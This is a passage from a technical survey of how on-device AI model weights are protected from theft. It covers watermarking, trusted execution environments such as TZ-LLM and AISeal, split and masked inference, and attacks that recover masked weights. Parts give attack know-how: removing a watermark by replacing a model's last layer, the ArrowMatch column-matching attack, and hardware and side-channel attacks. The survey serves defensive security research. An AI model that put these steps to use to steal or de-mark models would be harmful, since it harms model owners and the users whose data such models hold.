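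THEMIS marked 327 of the 403 apps. It failed on the others because they resisted repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption, so the protections that slow down thieves can also stop an app store from marking a model. Nearly all the tests used image classifiers. Two small text classifiers gave the preset answer for over 85 per cent of marked inputs, but the paper doesn't test a model that generates text.

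### Whether the mark survives reuse

A thief may convert the model to another format, encrypt it, or put new software around it. In *SoK*, Huang and colleagues warn that each of these changes can interfere with a watermark while leaving the model useful, but they give no measurements. Encryption hides a mark in the weights, but an owner who can send images to the thief's app can still test for a trigger. A trigger can also survive conversion, though the evidence comes from only one app. To mark that app's model, which was in PyTorch Mobile, another format for phones, THEMIS converted it to TensorFlow Lite, added the mark and converted it back, and the trigger still worked.

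New software around the model may be a bigger problem. The thief's app could crop or blur each image before the model receives it, which might remove the trigger. It could also merge several answers into one broad category, which would hide the preset answer.

Fine-tuning is the most important test of an ownership mark on a model that people will adapt, but the evidence that marks survive it is weak. Sun and colleagues warned in 2020 that retraining could make a stolen model look very different. The 2025 *THEMIS* paper reports that its marks remain detectable in copies trained on a marked model's outputs, but it leaves out fine-tuning and pruning (deleting less important weights) because it assumes that models in apps are read-only and cannot train. That assumption no longer holds, since THEMIS itself makes such models writable and Guyomard and colleagues restored gradients to the SafetyCore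 model.

Huang and Chen explain that developers who adapt a classifier to a new task typically keep its earlier layers and replace the last one. THEMIS puts its mark in the last layer, so a thief who replaced that layer would delete the mark without knowing it was there. Further training on the same task would keep the layer and might leave the mark above the 40 per cent threshold, but neither *THEMIS* nor *SoK* measures this.

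If the thief used LoRA, the base weights would stay fixed, so a mark in them would remain in the thief's copy, and an owner who obtained the file could find it. Merging the adapter into the base would change those weights. In either case, the adapter alters the model's answers, which could weaken a trigger even if the thief did not intend to remove it.

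## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

Running the whole model in a TEE hides it from an attacker who controls the operating system, but phones were not designed for this. TrustZone typically reserves only 10 to 32 MB of memory (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *ASGARD*), and phone makers leave the NPU in the normal world for other apps to use. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 GB and is very slow without the NPU. Several research prototypes have overcome both limits, but they support only inference, not training.

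### From power-on to the first answer

The systems differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps.

1. The device starts up. Each piece of software checks the signature on the next before running it, beginning with code that the manufacturer built into the chip. This chain of checks, known as secure boot, stops an attacker from replacing the software that enforces isolation.
2. The trusted software creates the protected environment. In ASGARD it also hands over two secret keys, one for signing attestations and one for sealing, which means encrypting files so that only the same environment can open them again.
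3. The environment contacts the model's maker and identifies itself by attestation.
4. The maker releases the model. In ASGARD the maker sends it over an encrypted connection, and the environment seals a copy for later use. TZ-LLM instead stores an encrypted model on the device, along with an encrypted copy of its key. Only the TEE's operating system can decrypt that key, and it gives access only to the app that runs the model.
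5. The ordinary operating system fetches the encrypted file from storage. The TEE decrypts it in protected memory.
6. The TEE takes over the NPU and runs the model. The normal world cannot use the NPU's controls until the job finishes.
7. The answer goes back to the app that asked for it.

Because of the last step, an attacker can still query the model. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tested how much hiding the weights helps against membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Hiding the weights lowered the attacker's success rate by only 8.3 per cent on average.

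### TrustZone, protected virtual machines and CCA

TrustZone's protected side, the secure world, can cover only a few contiguous blocks of physical memory, typically eight. It runs a small, specialised operating system that cannot use the NPU maker's standard driver.

A protected virtual machine is a separate system, usually running Linux, that shares the phone with Android. A small program called a hypervisor controls which memory each can reach. Android's hypervisor is pKVM, which according to Google's *Android Security* has achieved SESIP Level 5, the top level of a certification scheme for connected devices. Google describes the result as "hardware-isolated", but *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) objects that hardware does not enforce this isolation. The processor blocks forbidden memory accesses, but it follows tables that the hypervisor writes, so a mistake in the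 hypervisor could expose everything.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds protected virtual machines called realms. The hardware checks which security state, or "world", each memory access comes from, so neither the main hypervisor nor TrustZone's software can read a realm's memory. A trusted manager of about 27,000 lines of code mediates between the realm and the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines.

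| | TrustZone | Protected virtual machine | CCA realm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | A few unbroken blocks | Any free pages | Any free pages |
| Software inside | Vendor-approved apps | Ordinary Linux and drivers | Ordinary Linux and drivers |
| Other software that must be trustworthy | Secure-world system, firmware | Hypervisor, secure-world system, firmware | Realm manager, firmware |
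| Availability | Most Arm phones | Some Android phones | No commercial hardware in April 2026 |

On current Arm phones, a protected virtual machine also depends on TrustZone. Moon and colleagues have to trust the secure world because its privileged software can read all of the normal world's memory, including the hypervisor's. A flaw in a phone maker's TrustZone software could therefore expose a model even if it runs outside TrustZone. CCA is designed to remove this dependence.

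### How TZ-LLM loads and runs a model

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first measured how long a device takes if it simply runs a language model inside TrustZone. The test used Llama-3-8B, stored at 8 bits per weight, and a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Preparing the model took 11.6 seconds. This included 2.3 seconds to start the software, 0.9 to decrypt the weights and up to 4.2 to find enough unbroken memory, because Linux had to move other apps' data. Processing the prompt without the NPU then took another 164 seconds.

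TZ-LLM cuts the preparation time by overlapping it with the calculation. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the order in which it needs the weights is known in advance. While the device computes one layer, TZ-LLM reserves memory for the following layers, reads them from storage and decrypts them. If these jobs compete for the processor, the calculation runs first, followed by whichever loading job it will need soonest. After answering, TZ-LLM releases memory from the last layer backwards, so the early layers can stay in one unbroken block for the next prompt.

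The NPU's driver and the Linux code it relies on total more than 60,000 lines, and moving them into the TEE would add many potential bugs there. TZ-LLM leaves the full driver in Linux to schedule jobs and manage power, and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE. For each protected job, Linux schedules an empty placeholder. When the placeholder's turn comes, the small driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and then gives the NPU access to protected memory. If it gave access before completing the first two steps, a job that an attacker had started earlier might be able to read the weights. The small driver also numbers the protected jobs so that a compromised Linux cannot repeat or reorder them.

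Wang and colleagues tested four models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on a development board with 16 GB of memory. They mainly compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected system that also loads the weights from storage for each request. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer than this system to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. It cut the wait for the first token by 76 to 91 per cent compared with the simple TrustZone version.

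TZ-LLM's overhead is higher when the baseline is an unprotected model that is already in memory. Against that baseline, its overhead on the first token was 2.5× to 3.7× for short chat prompts and 8 to 21 per cent for longer prompts. Keeping some layers in protected memory between requests reduces this overhead but leaves less memory for other apps.

### FlexServe, ASGARD and AgenTEE

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the model in TrustZone's secure world but keeps the weights in ordinary memory pages, so it doesn't have to find an unbroken block of memory. A small monitor hides these pages by removing them from Linux's address tables, though Linux still manages them and can request them back. Reserving 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44. On average, the first token arrived 2.44 times as fast as in a TrustZone version that already used overlapped loading and the NPU, and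 ordinary apps kept 97.2 per cent of their normal performance.

Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected hiding pages in this way. In their tests, ordinary apps ran 2 per cent slower on average, and up to 9.8 per cent slower, while the extra address tables were in use. The tables also don't stop other chips in the device from reading memory directly. FlexServe prevents this by having its monitor control those chips' access as well. To limit the slowdown, it switches the protection off when no protected model has run for a while. Before the protection is switched back on, firmware checks that nobody has altered the monitor. However, Wang and colleagues note that the protected memory must be erased before the protection is switched off, so the model has to be loaded again for the next request. FlexServe's monitor also adds about 4,500 lines of trusted code.

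ASGARD uses a protected virtual machine and gives it direct control of the NPU, so the manufacturer's driver works unchanged. The hypervisor resets the NPU whenever control of it switches, to clear leftover data. Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD on models for detecting objects and understanding text, not on large language models, and found almost no slowdown. One detector ran 1.36 per cent faster than its unprotected version because they had also reduced the number of times it returned control to Android from 13 to 2.

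AgenTEE protects an AI agent, which is a language model with software that lets it use outside apps. The model, the agent's code and the outside apps each run in their own realm, and each company checks its realm by attestation before sending anything secret. The overhead was under 5.15 per cent compared with running the same parts as ordinary processes. This figure comes from a prototype that imitates CCA on an existing board, because no CCA hardware was on sale. In an earlier simulation, Abdollahi and colleagues (2025) estimated the overhead of running a model in a realm at up to 22 per cent, but they counted instructions rather than measuring time.

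All four systems ran on development boards, so their results don't show how a protected model would perform on a phone that heats up and slows down, as Geyko and colleagues' iPhone did.

### Google's On-device AI seal

Google announced On-device AI seal, or AISeal, on 7 October 2026. In *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, Ang and Jiang (2026) describe a protected virtual machine that runs on pKVM, the hypervisor that ASGARD extends. This machine can hold a searchable database of the owner's emails, messages and calendar. The plan is for AI agents to query the database and run a model inside the same virtual machine, so that only the final answer passes to Android. For example, a user could ask for a summary of the day's appointments without exposing the database to Android.

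The seal protects the owner's data from malware or an attacker who has taken over Android. TZ-LLM and ASGARD instead aim to keep the model maker's weights from the owner. Running foundation models in the seal depends on future work to connect it to AICore, the service that provides Gemini Nano, so the launch does not by itself keep Gemini Nano's weights from the owner.

A compromised Android could still read the answers it receives. Wu and colleagues state that FlexServe cannot protect the prompts and answers of apps in the normal world either. If a phone trained a personal adapter on data inside the protected hardware, the training and the finished adapter would also have to stay there, since an adapter can memorise its training data.

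### What the threat models leave out

| System | What it protects | Attacks it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Weights and intermediate results | Physical access, side channels, cryptographic attacks, denial of service |
| FlexServe | Weights, and the inputs and outputs of apps that also run in the TEE | Physical access, side channels, denial of service |
| ASGARD | Weights | Physical access, side channels |
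| AgenTEE | Weights, agent code and prompts, app secrets | Physical access, side channels, broken cryptography |

A side channel is an indirect clue to secret data, such as how long a calculation takes. TZ-LLM creates two, because it exposes the size of each block of weights and the running time of each NPU job to Linux. Wang and colleagues say these could reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights. They knew of no public report of anyone stealing a language model's weights from a device through a side channel.

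Leaving out physical attacks is a bigger gap, because the device's owner can open the phone. These systems protect the weights from owners who use only software, as most probably do, but not from a well-equipped competitor who buys a phone and attacks its hardware in a laboratory.

The best-known recent physical attacks are on server chips. In autumn 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all of which place an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory. The TEEs on these servers encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result, which helps an attacker. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected program look like a genuine TEE, and a model maker might then send the model to it. HyperTheft (2024) and CipherSteal (2025),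 both cited by Abdollahi and colleagues (2025), use software to exploit patterns in encrypted memory. HyperTheft targets a model's weights and CipherSteal its inputs.

These results don't transfer directly to phones. Manufacturers solder a phone's memory in place, often on top of the processor, which makes it harder to insert a device between the two. But TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so an attacker who did get access to the connection could read the weights. In a different kind of physical attack in December 2025, researchers at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, used electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a MediaTek phone chip during start-up and gained control at its highest privilege level, above TrustZone's operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues also point to earlier research on serious software attacks that exploited flaws in TrustZone systems.

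### Flaws in the software inside

A TEE keeps other software out, but it does not fix bugs in the program it protects. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, August 2026) describes ten security flaws in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Five were still unpatched on 1 June. Several involve one part of the program freeing memory while another part is still using it, which can let an attacker take control. One such flaw was in sample code for Android that many developers had copied into their apps.

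TZ-LLM's protected app is built on llama.cpp, which Abdollahi and colleagues also used for the language models in their 2025 simulation. The ten flaws may not all affect both systems. The two that Tokarev and Itach explain in most detail are in the Android sample code and in a web server, and TZ-LLM's design needs neither. TZ-LLM also verifies the model file with checksums, which should block attacks that rely on a corrupted file.

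OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) records a flaw closer to the core program, in the code that restores saved working data. An attacker who can alter the saved file can make affected versions of llama.cpp read neighbouring memory that they shouldn't. Inside a TEE, that memory could hold weights or private text. A protected system that restores saved data from ordinary storage must therefore verify it before use.

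On-device adaptation adds more files of this kind. If users can load their own adapters, the protected program has to read untrusted files that the maker's checksum for the base model doesn't cover. Attestation can show that a device is running an old, vulnerable version, but this only helps if the maker tracks new flaws and refuses to release the model to that version. FlexServe uses its own 8,300-line program instead of llama.cpp. That is less code to check, but fewer people have examined it.

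### What training would add

Training needs memory for gradients, optimiser values and activations, which are intermediate results saved from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. The following estimate is for a model with 3 billion parameters, 36 blocks and a width of 2,048, trained on one 512-token text at a time.

For full fine-tuning, suppose that each weight and each gradient takes 2 bytes and the two optimiser values take 4 bytes each:

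3 billion × (2 + 2 + 8) bytes = 36 GB

For LoRA, suppose that the base weights take half a byte each and that rank-8 adapters modify two square matrices in every block. The number of trained parameters is

36 × 2 × 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) ≈ 2.4 million

At 4 bytes each for the parameter, its gradient and its two optimiser values, these take about 38 MB. Activations depend mainly on the length of the text. If each block keeps about 20 lists of 2,048 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number, they take

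36 × 512 × 20 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.5 GB

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Adapter | None | 0.01 GB |
| Gradients | 6 GB | 0.01 GB |
| Optimiser values | 24 GB | 0.02 GB |
| Activations | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Total | 37.5 GB | About 3 GB |

The software can store only the input to each block and recalculate the rest during the backward pass, which reduces activation memory to about 0.1 GB but takes more time. The estimate leaves out the model's scores for every possible next token, which can add several hundred megabytes if the software stores them all at once.

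Full fine-tuning would not fit on any ordinary phone, since Wang and colleagues put the upper limit for phone memory at 24 GB, but LoRA would. TZ-LLM already runs a 3-billion-parameter model whose 8-bit weights take 3.3 GB, and an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights take 7.9 GB. Space would still be tight on many phones. Wu and colleagues found that a 16 GB phone was using 8.83 GB of memory immediately after starting up.

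None of the four prototypes supports training. In principle, they could load an adapter trained elsewhere, because a merged adapter is part of the weights. Abdollahi and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions personalisation as a possible use but tests only inference. The AgenTEE paper cites earlier use of TEEs on edge devices for federated learning, where the usual aim is to shield gradients rather than hide a foundation model's weights.

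The existing designs would need several changes to support LoRA training. TZ-LLM loads layers in forward order, but the backward pass uses them in reverse, so TZ-LLM would have to load the weights twice per step or keep them all in memory. FlexServe's NPU code multiplies 8-bit integers, whereas gradients usually need more precision. Training would also occupy protected memory for much longer than answering a prompt does. When Linux needs memory back, FlexServe can erase weights because it can reload them from storage. Optimiser values and a half-trained adapter have no other copy, so FlexServe would have to encrypt and save them before erasing them, as it already does with the working data of a conversation.

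A changing adapter also creates a security problem that a fixed model doesn't. Sealing stops an attacker from reading or altering a saved adapter, but not from replacing it with an older sealed copy, which the TEE would accept as genuine. This could undo a safety correction or bring back personal data that had been removed at the owner's request. To prevent such replacement, the TEE needs a tamper-proof record of which version is the latest. Attestation would not detect the replacement, because in designs such as CCA it describes the software that the protected environment started with, not later changes to the adapter.

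## Splitting a model between protected hardware and a fast, untrusted chip

TZ-LLM and similar systems give a TEE temporary control of the NPU, which requires new trusted code on the device. The alternative is to leave the fast chip in the normal world and give it only work that reveals little about the model, while the TEE does the rest.

Designers want the fast chip because TEEs have little memory and slow arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues ran three image classifiers on a desktop PC, first entirely inside an Intel SGX TEE and then on an unprotected GPU. The TEE handled 1.6 to 7.7 images a second, below the roughly 30 needed for real-time use, while the GPU handled 103 to 495.

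| Kind of split | Inside the TEE | On the fast chip | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| By layer | A few whole layers | The other layers, readable | DarkneTZ, Serdab |
| By sensitive part | Small pieces that hold private information | The other weights, readable | TEESlice, TensorShield |
| Masked offloading | Light operations and corrections | Disguised weights | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

### Hiding a few layers

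*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi et al., 2020) puts the layers nearest the model's output in the TEE and leaves the others outside. *Serdab* instead hides the layers nearest the input. Both designs depend on the exposed layers revealing little more than the model's answers do.

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption. They sorted ten published designs into five categories and attacked one from each. Their attacker has a public pre-trained model like the one that the victim model was fine-tuned from, and proceeds in four steps:

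1. Work out the victim's architecture and download a matching public model.
2. Copy the victim's exposed weights into the public model, keeping the public weights wherever the victim's are hidden.
3. Query the victim to label a small set of images, fewer than 1 per cent of the number in its training set, and train the surrogate on them.
4. Use the surrogate's confidence scores for membership inference.

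The attack is strong because of the second step. Fine-tuning starts from the public weights, so they are a good substitute for the hidden ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original tests of DarkneTZ and of Magnitude, another of the five designs, used weaker attackers who did not start from a public model.

They tested three classifiers on four image datasets, which gives 12 combinations. The table shows average ratios to the black-box reference and the number of copies that came within five percentage points of the exposed model, the margin Zhou and colleagues use to define theft.

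| Design | What the TEE hides | Accuracy ratio | Copies within five points | Membership inference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 12 of 12 | 1.39 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 5 of 12 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 7 of 12 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 4 of 12 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers; the rest are rescaled | 3.76 | 4 of 12 | 1.16 |
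| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers; the rest are masked | 4.28 | 10 of 12 | 1.39 |
| TEESlice | Separately trained private parts | 1.23 | 0 of 12 | 1.00 |

None of the five earlier designs came close to black-box protection, but most lowered the quality of the attacker's copies. For example, the classifier VGG16 scored 72.78 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. With DarkneTZ's split, the attacker's copy scored 63.68 per cent, compared with 10.93 per cent for the black-box reference. The copy made under DarkneTZ is too inaccurate to count as theft by the five-point rule, but it would still be useful to a thief. An attacker with more data might also close the gap, since this one had very little.

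The membership inference figures are less reliable. The black-box reference is exactly 50.00 per cent in all 12 combinations, which looks like an assumption that the attacker can only guess. Hiding the weights made little difference to membership inference in Abdollahi and colleagues' tests, so a real black box probably leaks more than the reference suggests.

Zhang and colleagues found that hiding more of the model could reduce model stealing to about the black-box level. On average, this meant doing between 82 and 95 per cent of the model's arithmetic inside the TEE, which removes most of the benefit of splitting. The share needed was also hard to predict. When they hid the final layers of AlexNet, another classifier, 39 per cent was enough for two of the datasets, but the other two needed 100 per cent.

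### Separating the private parts before training

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers fine-tuning the whole model on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, the private data may have changed every weight. Their design, TEESlice, separates the parts before this training. It freezes a public model, called the backbone, and trains only small added pieces, called slices, on the private data, so the exposed weights are the same ones anyone can download.

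Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and passes its result to a nearby later layer. Training starts with many slices and learns an importance score for each. The software then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the victim model's. The TEE runs the remaining slices and the non-linear layers, and the GPU runs the backbone's matrix multiplications.

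The TEE must also hide the values that pass between the two. An attacker who saw enough of a slice's inputs and outputs could solve for its weights. Before sending a layer's input h to the GPU, the TEE therefore adds a random list of numbers r, called a one-time pad. If W is the layer's public weight matrix, then

(h + r)W − rW = hW

The GPU computes the first term and the TEE subtracts the second, rW. Because rW doesn't depend on the user's input, the TEE can calculate it while the device is idle. But it needs a new r each time, so this only changes when the work is done. To check that the GPU has multiplied correctly, the TEE chooses a secret random vector s and calculates Ws in advance. It then tests whether (hW)s equals h(Ws), which takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

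On average, TEESlice did about 5 per cent of its arithmetic inside the TEE. It processed between 41 and 86 images a second, which is enough for real-time use. The GPU's calculations took less than 3 per cent of the running time, and the rest went on the slices, the non-linear layers and transfers between the TEE and the GPU. The average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34 per cent, excluding AlexNet, which became more accurate because the backbone was a better model. TEESlice's advantage over other splits depends on the attack. Hiding the final layers reduced membership inference to guessing with 16.5 per cent of the arithmetic in the TEE, about three times TEESlice's share.

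In some cases the attacker still did better against TEESlice than against the black box. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 30.87 per cent against TEESlice and 14.62 against the black box. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100, they found no significant difference between the two defences. In a small test of BART on three language tasks, copies averaged 55.49 per cent against TEESlice and 56.05 against the black box, while the exposed model scored 81.46.

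This approach suits on-device adaptation because LoRA also freezes the base weights and trains only a small added part. Zhang and colleagues suggest using LoRA adapters as the slices to protect large language models, but they did not test this. With a rank-8 adapter on a 768 by 768 layer, the TEE would do about 2 per cent as many multiplications as the fast chip. The developer would have to keep the adapter separate from the base weights and use a public base model, because the split leaves the base weights readable.

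### Choosing the most revealing weights

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, return to splitting a finished model, but choose the hidden parts more precisely. They work with tensors, the separate blocks of weights that make up a layer, and give each one a score:

score = importance in training × change in attention

The first factor measures how much recent changes to the tensor's weights reduced the training error. The second compares the victim with the public model using Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image influenced an answer. A tensor that behaves as it does in the public model gets a low score, because hiding it would achieve little.

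TensorShield then simulates an attack by training a surrogate from the exposed tensors. It hides enough high-scoring tensors to keep the surrogate within, for example, one percentage point of the score it would reach against a fully hidden model. It processes each protected tensor in the TEE or sends it masked to the GPU, whichever is faster. Sun and colleagues report almost the same protection as hiding the whole model, with inference 5.85 times as fast on average as designs that protect every layer.

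That protection depends on how good the simulated attacker is. The remaining tensors were still trained on private data, which is the weakness TEESlice was designed to avoid. A thief with more data or a better training method could extract more from them than the simulated attacker did. A language model would also need a different way to measure the change in attention, because Grad-CAM produces maps of images.

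### Multiplying by disguised weights

Masked offloading lets the fast chip do nearly all the arithmetic without fully exposing any layer. It works because matrix multiplications contain most of a language model's weights and take most of the computing time. The remaining operations, such as normalisation, need little enough computation to run in the TEE.

It is convenient here to write a layer as XW, where X has one row for each token. Zhou and colleagues describe masking in three steps:

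1. The TEE transforms W into a disguised matrix W̃ and releases it.
2. The fast chip computes XW̃.
3. The TEE corrects the result to get XW.

The correction has to be exact and much cheaper than computing XW directly. This rules out the most obvious mask, a matrix R filled with random numbers. The TEE would release W + R and correct the result by subtraction:

X(W + R) − XR = XW

If the random numbers are large enough, W + R reveals almost nothing about W. But R is as big as W and has no structure that would speed up the multiplication, so computing XR takes as long as computing XW, and the masking saves the TEE no work. The TEE also can't compute XR in advance, as TEESlice does with rW, because X depends on what the user types.

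Published schemes therefore use masks with a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues identify four basic operations. The last column below gives the number of multiplications the TEE needs per token to correct a 768 by 768 layer, assuming a sparse mask that changes 1 per cent of the entries and a low-rank mask of rank 2. The layer itself needs 589,824 multiplications per token.

| Operation | Released matrix | Correction in the TEE | Multiplications per token |
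|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is nearly all zeros | Subtract XS | About 5,900 |
| Low-rank mask | W + L, where L = UVᵀ and U and V are thin | Subtract (XU)Vᵀ | 3,072 |
| Column permutation | WΠ, which shuffles the columns | Put the columns back in order | None, only copying |
| Column scaling | WD, which multiplies column i by a number dᵢ | Divide column i by dᵢ | 768 divisions |

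The low-rank mask L = UVᵀ has the same form as a LoRA adapter. It can change every entry of W, but the TEE never has to build L in full, because it multiplies X by U and then by Vᵀ.

### How published schemes use these operations

Zhou and colleagues classify the best-known schemes as follows. Some keep one mask for each matrix, while others change it from time to time.

| Scheme | Operations | Does the mask change? |
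|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask on about 0.002% of the weights | No |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | Yes |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | No |
| SOTER | Scaling, with one number for a whole layer | Yes |
| TSQP | Scaling, combined with quantisation | No |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | Yes |

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, use permutation as a form of access control. In each block of the model, they shuffle the rows of the first three attention matrices with a secret permutation π. For one of them, the released matrix is πᵀW. It gives the right answer only if the columns of its input are in the matching order:

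(Xπ)(πᵀW) = XW

Every block has its own permutation, and the TEE rearranges each block's output into the order the next block needs. A thief who copies the model's files gets matrices that don't fit together. Li and colleagues compare the scheme to requiring fresh permission for every request. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ ways to order 768 rows, too many to guess, but an attacker can use the public model as a guide to the right order.

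ArrowCloak combines three of the operations:

W̃ = (WD₁ + v1ᵀD₂)Π

Here v is a secret column of numbers and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The scheme scales each column of W, adds a different multiple of v to each, and then shuffles the columns. The added part has rank 1, because all its columns are multiples of v.

These formulas cover only the weights. A complete system must also protect the values between layers. As *Amulet* explains, an attacker who sees the output of a non-linear step may be able to work out its input, which is the true result of the multiplication before it. With enough examples, the attacker can then solve a set of linear equations for W. TransLinkGuard, for instance, adds one-time pads to some of the values between layers.

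### Why every combination has the same form

A designer might hope to get a stronger scheme by applying the four operations many times in a clever order. Zhou and colleagues prove that the order doesn't matter. Any combination that stays cheap enough for the TEE can be written as

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S is sparse, L is low-rank, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them.

The proof rearranges a sequence of operations using a few rules:

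- Two scalings in a row make one scaling, and two permutations make one permutation.
- Shuffling and then scaling is the same as scaling by rearranged factors and then shuffling, so ΠD = D′Π.
- A sparse mask is still sparse after shuffling or scaling, and a low-rank mask is still low-rank.
- The sum of a few sparse masks is sparse, and the sum of a few low-rank masks is low-rank.

For example, suppose a scheme shuffles the columns, adds a sparse mask and then scales the result. The released matrix is

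(WΠ + S)D = (W + SΠ⁻¹)ΠD = (W + SΠ⁻¹)D′Π

Since SΠ⁻¹ is also sparse, this has the standard form with no low-rank part. A longer sequence of masks works the same way, although each extra mask makes the total less sparse or raises its rank. If the total becomes too dense or its rank too high, the correction takes too much computation and the theorem no longer applies.

The standard form contains all six schemes in the table as special cases. LoRO, for instance, sets S to zero and leaves out the scaling and shuffling. Zhou and colleagues call the form the "security boundary" of the family, meaning that no combination of the four operations can be more secure. The form could still be easy to break, and an attack that works against it in general would threaten every scheme in the family.

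*MirageNet*, by Zheng and colleagues, is not in the table but uses a closely related masking scheme for image models. It protects convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that an image model slides across a picture. The scheme subtracts one secret combination of random kernels from every kernel in a layer, adds decoy kernels and shuffles them all together. The GPU applies all the kernels, and the TEE discards the decoys' outputs and adds back what the subtraction removed.

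The scheme subtracts the same combination from every real kernel, so it is a low-rank mask with shuffling and decoys. An attacker who could tell the real kernels from the decoys could subtract one real kernel from another, cancelling the mask and leaving the difference between the two original kernels.

### Masks that mix rows and columns

The four operations may move, stretch or partly cover each column of W, but they keep the columns separate. Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations, one that blends columns and one that blends rows. In the version they tested, each released column combines two original columns, and the second operation does the same to the rows. Nearly all entries in the blending matrices and their inverses are zero, so the TEE can still undo the blending with little computation.

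*Amulet* goes further and multiplies W on both sides by dense random matrices. It avoids the cost problem by letting the masks of neighbouring layers cancel on the GPU. The input to a layer arrives as PXQ₁, and the released weights are Q₁⁻¹WQ₂. Their product is

(PXQ₁)(Q₁⁻¹WQ₂) = P(XW)Q₂

Each layer's output is already masked in the form the next layer needs, so the trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't have to correct it. The TEE only masks the model's input and unmasks its final output, whereas most earlier schemes need the TEE at every layer.

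Non-linear steps are harder because they act on each number separately and would ruin a dense mask. Before such a step, the GPU multiplies by specially prepared matrices that replace the dense mask with shuffling and further random factors. It then applies the step and restores the dense mask. The extra matrices increased the size of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 90 to 266 MB. Models generally took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as they did unprotected.

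*Amulet* includes a proof that the masked model reveals no information at all about the original weights, but this claim is too strong. In each attention block, two of the released matrices are N⁻¹W₁S and S⁻¹W₂N, where N and S are secret masks and W₁ and W₂ are the original weights. An attacker can multiply them:

(N⁻¹W₁S)(S⁻¹W₂N) = N⁻¹(W₁W₂)N

The product has the same eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) as W₁W₂, because multiplying by N⁻¹ on one side and N on the other doesn't change them. The eigenvalues are not enough to reconstruct the weights, but they could help an attacker identify the public model that the victim model came from.

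## How masked weights have been recovered

Masked offloading protects a model only if an attacker can't undo the masks. Since 2025, researchers have undone most of the published masks, including several that others had designed to fix earlier ones. Most of their attacks compare the masked weights with the public model that the victim model was fine-tuned from.

### Matching columns by direction

Each column of a weight matrix is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

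Fine-tuning hardly changes these directions. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) compared fine-tuned columns with public ones in three models, using one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its original public column, while the next-closest public column was 0.80 away.

Scaling changes a column's length and permutation changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, therefore matches each released column to the public column closest in direction. It then rescales the released column to the length of its public counterpart and trains the resulting model on labelled data amounting to less than 1 per cent of the training set.

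Here is a small example with three columns of three numbers each.

| | Public column | After private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First | (30, 0, 40) | (30, 1, 40) |
| Second | (0, 30, 0) | (1, 30, 0) |
| Third | (−30, −30, −10) | (−31, −31, −10) |

Suppose the TEE doubles the first and third private columns, triples the second, and releases them in the order third, first, second. The attacker calculates these cosines:

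| Released column | With first public column | With second | With third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−62, −62, −20) | −0.59 | −0.69 | **1.00** |
| (60, 2, 80) | **1.00** | 0.02 | −0.61 |
| (3, 90, 0) | 0.02 | **1.00** | −0.71 |

The highest cosine in each row gives the correct match, so the shuffling has hidden nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on five schemes, including SOTER, TSQP and TransLinkGuard. On average, the stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box reference, compared with 1.70 times for a fully exposed model.

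### Adding a shared mask direction

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a repair. It adds multiples of one secret column, v, to the scaled columns, which changes all their directions.

ArrowCloak makes v by combining the private columns. In the example, adding all three gives v = (0, 0, 30). Suppose the TEE adds v once to the first scaled column, five times to the second and six times to the third.

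| Released column | With first public column | With second | With third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−62, −62, 160) | **0.50** | −0.34 | 0.27 |
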